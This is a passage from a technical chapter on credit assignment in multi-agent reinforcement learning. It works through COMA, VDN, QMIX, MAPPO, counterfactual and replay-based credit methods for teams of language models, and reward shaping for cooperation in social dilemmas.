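The practical problem with difference rewards is finding out what would have happened otherwise. For the three robots this takes one subtraction, but in a complex environment the designer needs a simulator that can replay the same moment with a different action, once for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that the video game StarCraft does not allow this, and that a suitable default action is often hard to choose. (Teams of language models that communicate only through recorded text are an exception, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State*.)

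Their method, COMA, trains a neural network, called the critic, to predict the counterfactual results. The critic estimates Q(s, a₁, …, a_N), the expected return if the agents take actions a₁, …, a_N in state s and then follow their current policies. During training, the critic can use the full state and everyone's actions. Each agent's policy uses only what that agent observes, so the agents can act without the critic after training.

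For each agent, COMA calculates an advantage, which measures how much better its action was than its usual behaviour:

Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ).

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions a′, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose them, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. This average, called the counterfactual baseline, replaces the default action.

In the robot example, robot 2 is at A and robot 3 is at B. If robot 1's policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each, the team's result is 16 for A or B and 20 for C, so the baseline is 0.6 × 16 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.2 × 20 = 16.8. Going to C has an advantage of 3.2 and staying at A has an advantage of −0.8, so the algorithm makes C more likely and A less likely. As the probability of C approaches 1, the baseline approaches 20 and the advantage of C approaches 0. Foerster and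 colleagues give this shrinking advantage as one reason why training was comparatively stable.

The baseline depends on the agent's policy, but its effect on learning averages to zero. This is because COMA subtracts the same number from the value of every action, and the actions' probabilities must add up to 1. COMA therefore still follows the slope of the team's return. It avoids the incentive to make teammates dependent because it uses the comparison only to reduce noise and does not add it up as a separate reward.

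Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as it could shoot. All agents received the same reward, based mainly on damage, kills and victory. The table shows average win percentages after training. In the first column of results, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. In the second, a central critic receives complete information, but the baseline is the overall expected return. The last column gives the results of a simple hand-written strategy.

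| Team | Separate critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA did better than the other learning methods in all four battles, although with the mixed team it did worse than the hand-written strategy. Replacing the ordinary baseline with the counterfactual one, which divides credit among the agents, added between 4 and 10 points. Giving the critic a view of the whole battle during training added more, between 13 and 27 points.

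### VDN and QMIX

COMA compares an agent's action with its alternatives. Value decomposition instead learns a separate value function for each agent and combines them into an estimate of the team's return. Sunehag and colleagues' version, the value-decomposition network (VDN), simply adds them up:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N.

Each Qᵢ uses only agent i's own observations and actions. The learning algorithm compares their sum, Q_tot, with the team's rewards and adjusts all the Qᵢ together, without giving any agent a reward of its own. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. Because Q_tot is a sum, these choices together also maximise it.

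Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven tasks, with ten training runs each, and those that used value decomposition did best. In Fetch, the learnt division also made sense, since an agent's own value rose shortly before it delivered an item, even though both agents received the reward. But when the map had only one narrow corridor, one agent became lazy even with decomposition unless the two shared network weights, which lets each benefit from what the other learns. Sharing weights caused trouble in another task, where an apple was worth 10 to the team if one agent ate it and only 1 if the other did.

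A sum also cannot represent every team's rewards. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows this with a game of two steps. First, agent 1 chooses between two tables. In the first table, every combination of actions pays 7. The second table is:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | 1 | 8 |

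The agents should choose the second table and both play Y. In that table, the benefit of playing Y is 1 if the partner plays X and 7 if the partner plays Y, but a sum of one value per agent has to use the same benefit in both cases. The closest sum, measured by squared error, gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5 for the four cells. VDN learnt 6.51 for the last cell, where both agents play Y. This is less than the reward of 7 from the first table, so VDN chose the first table.

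QMIX, the method that paper presents, learns the correct values and earns 8. It replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, subject to one condition:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. The network satisfies this condition, called monotonicity, because the weights it applies to the agents' values are never negative. As with VDN, each agent can then pick its own best action, and together these actions maximize the team's value. The weights can change with the state of the game, so the same individual values may give a different team value in another state.

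### A game that breaks QMIX's condition

Monotonicity requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever its teammates do at that moment. *QTRAN* tests this requirement with the following team game.

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Z** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

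X is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays X and its worst action otherwise, so no single ranking of its actions is correct. In the *QTRAN* (2019) experiments, the agents chose at random for 20,000 steps, so every method had ample experience of all nine cells. Both VDN and QMIX still settled on combinations of Y and Z, which give a reward of 0. QMIX estimated the value of playing X together at −8.08, close to the average of the 8 and the four −12s.

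For these payoffs, a monotonic estimate of 8 for X and X and −6 for everything else picks the right actions, with a total squared error of 288. The estimate QMIX learnt in the *QTRAN* experiment has an error of about 320, so QMIX had become stuck on an inferior estimate. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) is therefore not quite right to say that even the best monotonic estimate for this game leads to the wrong actions. The estimate it shows has an error of 400. Its argument does hold if the best payoff is 6 instead of 8, because the wrong ranking then has an error of 259 while the right one still has an error of 288.

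Their remedy is to count errors on the best combination more heavily than errors on the others. If the other eight cells have a weight of 0.1 in the version with 6, the error falls to about 29 for the right ranking and 93 for the wrong one. Rashid and colleagues prove that some such weight works for any payoffs. In practice the best combination is not known in advance, so one version of the algorithm gives more weight to combinations that it currently underestimates. This solved a hunting task that QMIX could not.

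Another solution, *QTRAN*, learns the joint values without restriction and then looks for individual values with the same best combination. It found the 8, but *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the practical version performs poorly in complex environments such as StarCraft. Work on the problem continues in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which finds the best monotonic estimate for a game by comparing the errors for all possible rankings of the actions.

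Agents can still choose well when the condition fails. If the 0 in the two-step game's second table were a 2, each agent's best action would depend on its partner's, but QMIX would still find the reward of 8. Whether the condition holds also depends on timing. It fails for the three robots if they choose simultaneously, because robot 1 should go to A only if nobody else does. If robot 1 can first see where the others are heading, its values can reflect that.

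### Team spirit

A simpler approach is to give each agent a mixture of its own reward and the team's. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Each of the five agents received

rᵢ′ = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τr̄,

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, r̄ is the average over its team and τ is a weight called "team spirit". At τ = 0 each agent learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same.

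If each robot's own reward is the equal split, this formula shows how much team spirit robot 1 needs. Moving to C lowers its own reward by 1 point and raises the team average by 4/3, so it gains by moving if 4τ/3 > 1 − τ, which means τ > 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that value, the mixture still rewards the wrong choice.

A designer can start with a low τ, which makes the effects of an agent's own actions easier to learn, and raise it later to align the agents' interests. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a second system, trained from scratch, started with τ at 0.3 and began moving to 0.8 after 13 days. OpenAI had planned to reach 1.0, but the system matched the original's skill before then. This shows that the schedule can work, but not how much it helped. The experiment was too large for OpenAI to compare different settings, and the paper does not claim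 that its settings were optimal.

### How well an undivided reward does

All these methods rest on the assumption that a plain team reward is too hard to learn from. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. All agents received the same team reward. During training, the value network used information about the whole game in one version, MAPPO, and only each agent's own observations in the other, IPPO. Neither version estimated individual contributions.

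The table shows median win percentages for six of the 23 StarCraft battles.

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| Mixed team of 10 against 12 | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| Mixed team of 8 against 9 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 70 | 39 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 |

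On most StarCraft maps, both versions of PPO did at least as well as QMIX with the same amount of experience. MAPPO's advantage was larger in six short football exercises, where it succeeded in 66 to 95 percent of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16 percent. Yu and colleagues made a fair effort to tune QMIX, searching as many options for it as for PPO. But each StarCraft figure comes from only six training runs, and in the battle of 8 against 9, MAPPO's results had a standard deviation of 34 points.

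The case for PPO is weaker when experience is scarce. When Yu and colleagues limited MAPPO to the same amount of experience as RODE, a more elaborate method, MAPPO won 52 percent of battles with the mixed team of ten and RODE won 90 percent. MAPPO still matched or beat RODE on ten of the 14 maps where they made this comparison, though.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, MAPPO, IPPO and VDN all scored about 24 on average. With five, MAPPO scored 23.0, VDN 21.3 and IPPO 20.8. These results suggest that PPO benefited on the larger team from a value network with information about the whole game, even though the reward remained undivided. Similarly, the central critic in the COMA experiment helped more than the counterfactual baseline. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which QMIX clearly outperformed COMA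 in StarCraft.

These results don't show that dividing credit is useless. PPO and QMIX differ in their whole approach to learning, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of credit assignment. A cleaner test would add a counterfactual baseline to MAPPO and change nothing else. The agents also shared one network in nearly all the tasks. Sharing weights fixed the lazy-agent problem in Fetch, so it may have prevented the same problem in the PPO agents.

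Urgun and Gungor's 2026 Overcooked experiment with MAPPO suggests that the method can still benefit from individual rewards. The extra rewards were tailored to each agent, but they also came much more often than deliveries, and either difference could explain the improvement. Giving both agents the average of the two extra rewards would separate these explanations, because the feedback would be just as frequent but no longer individual.

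## Credit assignment in teams of language models

In the StarCraft battles of the previous section, each agent chose from a short list of moves, but a language model's action is a whole message, often hundreds of words long. COMA averages over every action an agent could have taken. Nobody can list every possible message, so a training method has to sample a few alternatives. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because each joint attempt at a problem requires generating several messages. One experiment below allows only four joint attempts per problem, and another allows only eight.

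The models in a team usually have fixed roles, such as planning or writing the final answer, and each reads what earlier ones have written. The reward typically arrives only at the end, when a program checks the final answer, so it is the only training signal for every message in the run.

### One score for the whole team

MAPPO needs a separate network to estimate how well the agents can expect to do. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

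Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

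The simplest extension to a team of two, a planner and a solver, is to make eight complete runs and give both messages in a run the same advantage. A bad plan gets 1.73 if the solver succeeds anyway, and a good plan gets −0.58 if the solver fails. These errors average out over many runs because good plans succeed more often, but eight runs leave a lot of noise.

### Lazy agents in a team of two

Teams trained this way can develop the same laziness that Sunehag and colleagues found in grid worlds. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, in which a planner breaks down a maths problem and monitors progress while a worker does the calculations. The two alternate over several turns. After training, the worker often left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. Sharing weights had eliminated laziness in the Fetch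 task, but it did not prevent it here, where both roles used the same network with different prompts.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the network's access to one message while it predicted the next. The more its predictions changed, the more influence the message had. In ReMA, the worker's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 percent before training to 74.4 percent after, a loss of three problems. Adding a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent, but the worker still had less influence than before training.

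Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides the update from each run by the run's number of turns, T, so that long runs do not dominate. A turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/6 in a six-turn run. If both runs end in a right answer, the algorithm reinforces the choice that led to the short one three times as strongly. Early in training, runs with blank replies or simple summaries had fewer turns, so this weighting favored them.

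This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues claim that the short run also has the advantage when both answers are wrong, but their theorem implies the opposite, because the short run's larger update then discourages it more. If short and long runs succeed equally often, and as often as the group as a whole, the stronger encouragement and discouragement of short runs cancel on average. Dividing by T can speed up a shift towards short runs that already do better than average, but it does not create a general preference for them.

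Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. It averages this influence over messages with similar meanings from different runs, so the estimate depends less on wording. (The printed formula gives influential messages the lower score, presumably because of a sign error.) The worker can also discard its earlier replies and start again, and it earns a reward if ignoring them makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

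The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven maths benchmarks, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Single model trained with GRPO | Pair trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

The ReMA pairs did worse than one model trained alone, and the Dr. MAMR pairs did better. All the changes seem to contribute. On OlympiadBench, the smaller pair scored 52.3 with the full method, 47.9 with the division by T restored, 45.3 without the influence bonus and 50.6 without restarts. Some of the other benchmarks are too small to show much. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a fall from 20.0 to 13.3 percent means two fewer correct answers.

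The worker's influence also rose steadily under Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork. The method rewards influence directly, and a misleading message can change the next message as much as a helpful one can.

### CCPO: what if the agent had said nothing?

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, measure a message by its effect on the result. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. For each problem the pair makes four attempts together, and the Solver makes four more without the Thinker's message. CCPO matches each joint attempt with a solo one and bases the Thinker's reward on the difference,

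Δ = R_joint − R_solo.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so Δ is 1 if the pair succeeded and the Solver alone failed, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if the results match. This is a difference reward whose default action is to say nothing. CCPO rescales Δ using a running average of past differences, limits it to between −1 and 1, and then standardises it across the four attempts, as GRPO does.

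The Solver needs a different rule because removing it would leave no answer to score. Its reward is a weighted average of the rescaled joint and solo scores. The weight on the joint score is above one half if the Thinker has tended to help and below one half if it has tended to hurt.

The table compares CCPO with a shared reward, in percent of problems solved.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
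|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are small but consistent, while those on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, vary widely. Li and colleagues report single runs, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts. With another training algorithm, OLMo 3 7B scored lower on MATH500 with CCPO (84.4) than with the shared reward (87.0). Li and colleagues also tested the trained pairs without the Thinker. The Qwen2.5 7B Solver trained with CCPO scored 76.0 alone, more than the 75.4 of the pair trained on a shared reward, so a better Solver may account for much of CCPO's gain with that model.

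It is also doubtful that CCPO gives the Thinker a clearer signal. Suppose the four joint attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the solo attempts 1, 0, 1 and 0. The differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The Thinker's first and last messages get the same credit, although only the first led to a right answer, because the solo attempt paired with the first happened to succeed. The solo attempts don't involve the Thinker's messages, so pairing each with a joint attempt adds noise. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score can reduce noise compared with using the raw reward, but GRPO already allows for a problem's difficulty by subtracting the group mean.

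CCPO is also supposed to give a redundant Thinker no credit. But if the Solver always succeeds alone, subtracting its solo score of 1 turns joint scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 into differences of 0, 0, 0 and −1. Standardising these differences gives the same values as standardising the shared rewards, so the three redundant messages still get positive credit.

Li and colleagues also test SEPO, a signal that takes less compute, in which the two models rate themselves and each other. The ratings can shift the verdict of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2 for each model. The results are again mixed.

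### C3: replaying the same moment

Chen and colleagues have a more basic objection to removal. Without the Thinker's message, the Solver reads a prompt that it would not see in normal operation. The comparison measures the value of having a Thinker at all, but training requires an estimate of whether this message was better than others the Thinker might have written. Taking more samples does not fix this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that removal shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so the messages keep the same ranking. The shift matters when a method compares credit across agents or turns.

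They measured the shift by deleting the first agent's message in a team of three, on 150 problems. On the 52 problems where that message had a strong influence and the sampled alternatives differed in value, deleting it changed the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points, up or down. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled, leaving an average loss of 2 points. Part of the 20 points must be sampling noise, since each success rate comes from a small number of runs.

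Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. It returns to a point in the recorded conversation, samples several messages that the same agent could have written there, and lets the rest of the team finish each version. The credit for message j is

Aⱼ = average result after message j − average result after the other messages.

To train a planner and a solver as a team, C3 samples two plans for each problem and four solutions to each plan. Suppose plan A leads to three right answers and plan B to one. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the other's, so plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. C3 compares each solution with the other three solutions to the same plan, so a right answer from plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, while the right answer from plan B gets 1 − 0 = 1. A shared group score would give all four right answers equal credit and would reward plan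 B for the run in which the solver succeeded despite the worse plan.

Replaying is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the record contains everything that can affect the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. C3 can also redraw random events, but this adds noise. Replaying is no longer guaranteed to be exact if an agent changes something outside the record, such as a live database, because restoring the text does not restore the database.

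To test the credit assignments, Chen and colleagues continued each alternative another 16 times and ranked the alternatives by the results. C3's ranking, from four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking. Two such reference rankings correlate at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit. A network trained to predict the results, the kind COMA relies on, reached 0.29.

They then trained pairs of Qwen3 4B models, limiting each message to 512 or 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500.

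| Training method | Limit of 512 tokens | Limit of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 88.5 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| Shared group score | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

C3's 8-point lead under the tight 512-token limit is solid because it comes from five training runs per method. But with the longer limit, the untrained pair scored 88.5, more than any trained pair scored under the tight one. This suggests that much of C3's advantage came from teaching the models to fit their work into the limit. With the longer limit, C3 gained one point on MATH500 and an average of 2.3 points across four benchmarks, compared with an average of 1.2 for MAPPO. These gains come from one training run per method. The pair trained on a shared group score reached 89.0 partway through training, then collapsed to 1.9.

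C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting. It generates two plans and eight solutions per problem, while eight separate runs need eight plans and eight solutions.

The method ranks early messages in long chains unreliably. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The expected correlation between halves is S/(S + 2N), where S is the variance of the alternatives' true values and N is the noise variance of a four-run average. This gives 0.077/(0.077 + 0.046) = 0.63 for the team of two and 0.003/(0.003 + 0.098) = 0.03 for the chain of ten. The first agent in the chain of ten only restates the problem, so the alternative versions of its message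 have nearly equal value.

### A shared reward that did better

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) found that a counterfactual reward can do worse than an undivided one. They trained four copies of MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, to write reports on chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions, and a fourth combines their notes into a report. The reward is the sum of three automatic measures of how well the report agrees with a reference report in diagnoses, clinical details and wording.

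In the main version, all four agents shared this reward, and an algorithm related to GRPO compared rewards across a group of reports on the same image. In the counterfactual version, the fourth agent also wrote a report without one regional agent's notes, and that regional agent received the difference between the two reports' rewards. The fourth agent still received the full reward.

The table shows three clinical measures on two collections of X-rays. RadGraph measures agreement on clinical details, CheXbert measures agreement on diagnoses, and GREEN measures overall clinical correctness. GREEN was not part of the reward. Higher scores are better on all three.

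| Collection and measure | Single agent | Team, counterfactual reward | Team, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph | 0.299 | 0.292 | 0.316 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.556 |
| MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| IU X-ray, RadGraph | 0.358 | 0.349 | 0.365 |
| IU X-ray, CheXbert | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| IU X-ray, GREEN | 0.629 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

The shared reward also did better on the four other measures of wording in both collections. On IU X-ray, which the agents had not seen in training, the counterfactual team did worse than the single agent on all seven measures. The differences are modest, and we don't know how much they would vary between training runs because the table gives no spread.

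Baba and colleagues give the same explanation as Chen and colleagues: the fourth agent is in an unfamiliar situation without one set of notes, so the difference partly reflects how well it handles that situation. But if the regional agents write independently, the comparison report does not depend on what the removed agent wrote, so subtracting the report's reward should not push that agent in the wrong direction on average. The extra noise from generating and scoring a second report seems a more likely cause.

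The shared reward did not make the regional agents lazy either. On a measure of agreement about each side of the chest, the left agent's notes scored 0.214 for the left and 0.011 for the right, while the right agent's scored 0.257 for the right and 0.001 for the left. Each agent had a region that no other regional agent covered, and the graded reward carried more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. A shared reward is a sensible first choice for short workflows of this kind.

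Removing a role is better for finding out whether it is worth keeping, provided the rest of the team can do the task without it. Replay should help most when the record is complete, a program can check the result, and alternative messages differ clearly in value. None of these experiments compares all three approaches on the same team and task, so these expectations still need testing.

### Training only the orchestrator

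A developer can avoid dividing credit by training only one member of the team. Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K2.5, according to the model's 2026 technical report. An orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents that work in parallel, and only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are a fixed part of its environment, so it does not have to adjust to teammates that change while it learns. However, the sub-agents cannot adapt to the orchestrator.

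The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The first, r_perf, scores the final result. An orchestrator trained on r_perf alone can end up doing everything itself, which the Kimi team calls serial collapse, so r_parallel rewards it for launching sub-agents. But the orchestrator can collect this bonus by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. To discourage this, r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. This is only a partial safeguard, since trivial subtasks are easy to complete. The team reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so eventually only the final result counts.

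The Kimi team also limits the length of a run, counting the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel stage. Three sub-agents that take 10 steps each add 10 to the count, while three that take 28, 1 and 1 add 28. Splitting a task therefore lowers the count only if it shortens the longest branch.

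## Rewards that make agents value one another's outcomes

In a mixed-motive game, each agent's reward leaves out the effect of its actions on the others. A designer can counter this by making each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards.

### Social dilemmas that unfold over time

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action. In a longer game it has to learn a whole pattern of behaviour, such as leaving some fish for others. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to such games. Let R be each player's long-run return if both follow cooperative policies and P the return if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperative and defecting policies for which

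R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S,

and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both. The prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, has both greed and fear. The stag hunt also qualifies, through fear alone.

In Gathering, one of their games, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents trained with plentiful apples mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce and removal lasted long, agents learnt to fire often, because removing a rival left all the apples to them. The reward function was the same in every case, so a designer could not tell from it alone whether the agents would become aggressive.

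Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming the beam is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack, a hunting game where catching the prey together is the harder skill, larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

Much of the later research uses two games for groups of agents, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes five-player versions in which an agent earns 1 for each apple and can fine another agent, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps a river free of waste. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if the others clean.

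In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. An empty spot with at least three apples close by has a 5 percent chance of growing a new one at each step, so regrowth takes an average of 20 steps. With one apple nearby the average is 200 steps, and with none the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode. Each agent has an incentive to take the last apples before another agent does.

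Selfish learners do badly in both games. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), five selfish agents together earned about 0 points per episode in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Delay adds to the conflict of interest because, at the agents' discount factor of 0.99, an apple that grows back in 200 steps adds only 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13 to an agent's return.

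### Adding the partner's reward

The simplest change is to add w times the partner's reward to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent A then receives:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 + w |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Cooperation is therefore A's best choice whatever B does only if w exceeds 2/3. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The only stable pairs of fixed choices are then those in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, so a weight that is too low can lead to exploitation even when both agents have the same reward function.

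Each agent can also keep a share s of its own reward and pass the rest to its partner. This has the same effect as setting w = (1 − s)/s, so cooperation is dominant here if agents keep less than 60 percent. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a threshold of 75 percent for its prisoner's dilemma. The threshold here would also be 75 percent if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same measure to longer games. With n agents, the threshold is never below 1/n, because when every agent keeps 1/n and splits the rest equally among the others, each one's reward is already proportional to the total.

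Larger groups may need less altruism to cooperate. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) considers a prisoner's dilemma with n players in which cooperating costs a player c and gives each of the others b. If every player also receives a fraction of total welfare, the fraction needed for cooperation is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, this fraction is 1 for two players and 1/7 for five. It falls because each additional player receives the full benefit b. If the players had to divide a fixed benefit, a larger group would not make cooperation easier.

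### An altruist with a selfish partner

An agent with w above 2/3 cooperates even with a partner that always defects, so it gets 0 from the game while its partner gets 5. More training does not correct this, because the learning algorithm maximizes the modified reward. A selfish partner that is still learning also gets more reward by defecting, so the altruist's cooperation trains it to exploit the altruist.

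A designer who cares only about total welfare might accept this result, since the total is 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, but someone who owns only the altruist would not. A designer who controls all the agents can avoid this outcome by giving every one of them a high w, but this doesn't protect them against agents that other people have trained.

In some games a single altruist does well even by its original reward. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that making just one of two agents prosocial can improve the chance of reaching the better equilibrium. Suppose both agents in the stag hunt from the second section start by hunting stag with probability 0.7. A selfish agent prefers stag only if the other hunts it with probability above 0.75, so two selfish learners both drift towards hare. If A instead receives the sum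 of the two payoffs, stag is worth 6.5 to it and hare 3.9. B still prefers hare, but only by 3 to 2.8. If both learn at speeds proportional to these differences, A's probability of hunting stag passes 0.75 before B's has changed much. B then turns towards stag as well, and A ends up with an original reward of 4 instead of 3.

This works because both agents prefer the same equilibrium. It does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish partner prefers exploiting the altruist to cooperating with it.

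### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion makes an agent's reward depend on how its payoff compares with the others'. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain human behaviour in experiments, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. In a game with N players, agent i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

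where both sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. The two penalties are loosely called envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator now receives 5 − 5β, while one that cooperates back still receives 3, so cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator if β > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting yields 1, so defection is better whatever the two weights are. An agent with enough guilt cannot be exploited in equilibrium, but the game now has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

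As before, the outcome the agents reach depends on where they start. If both begin by cooperating half the time, cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if β > 0.6 + α. Envy makes cooperation harder to reach here because it further reduces an agent's reward when it cooperates with a defector, and the agents cannot punish defection.

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents receive apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This guilt weight is much smaller than 0.4, but an agent receives the penalty at every step while it is ahead. If the totals fade by 2.5 percent per step, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a single apple's contributions to the running total sum to 1/0.025 = 40 over time. The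 apple can therefore reduce the reward of an agent that is ahead of everyone by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, twice the apple's value.

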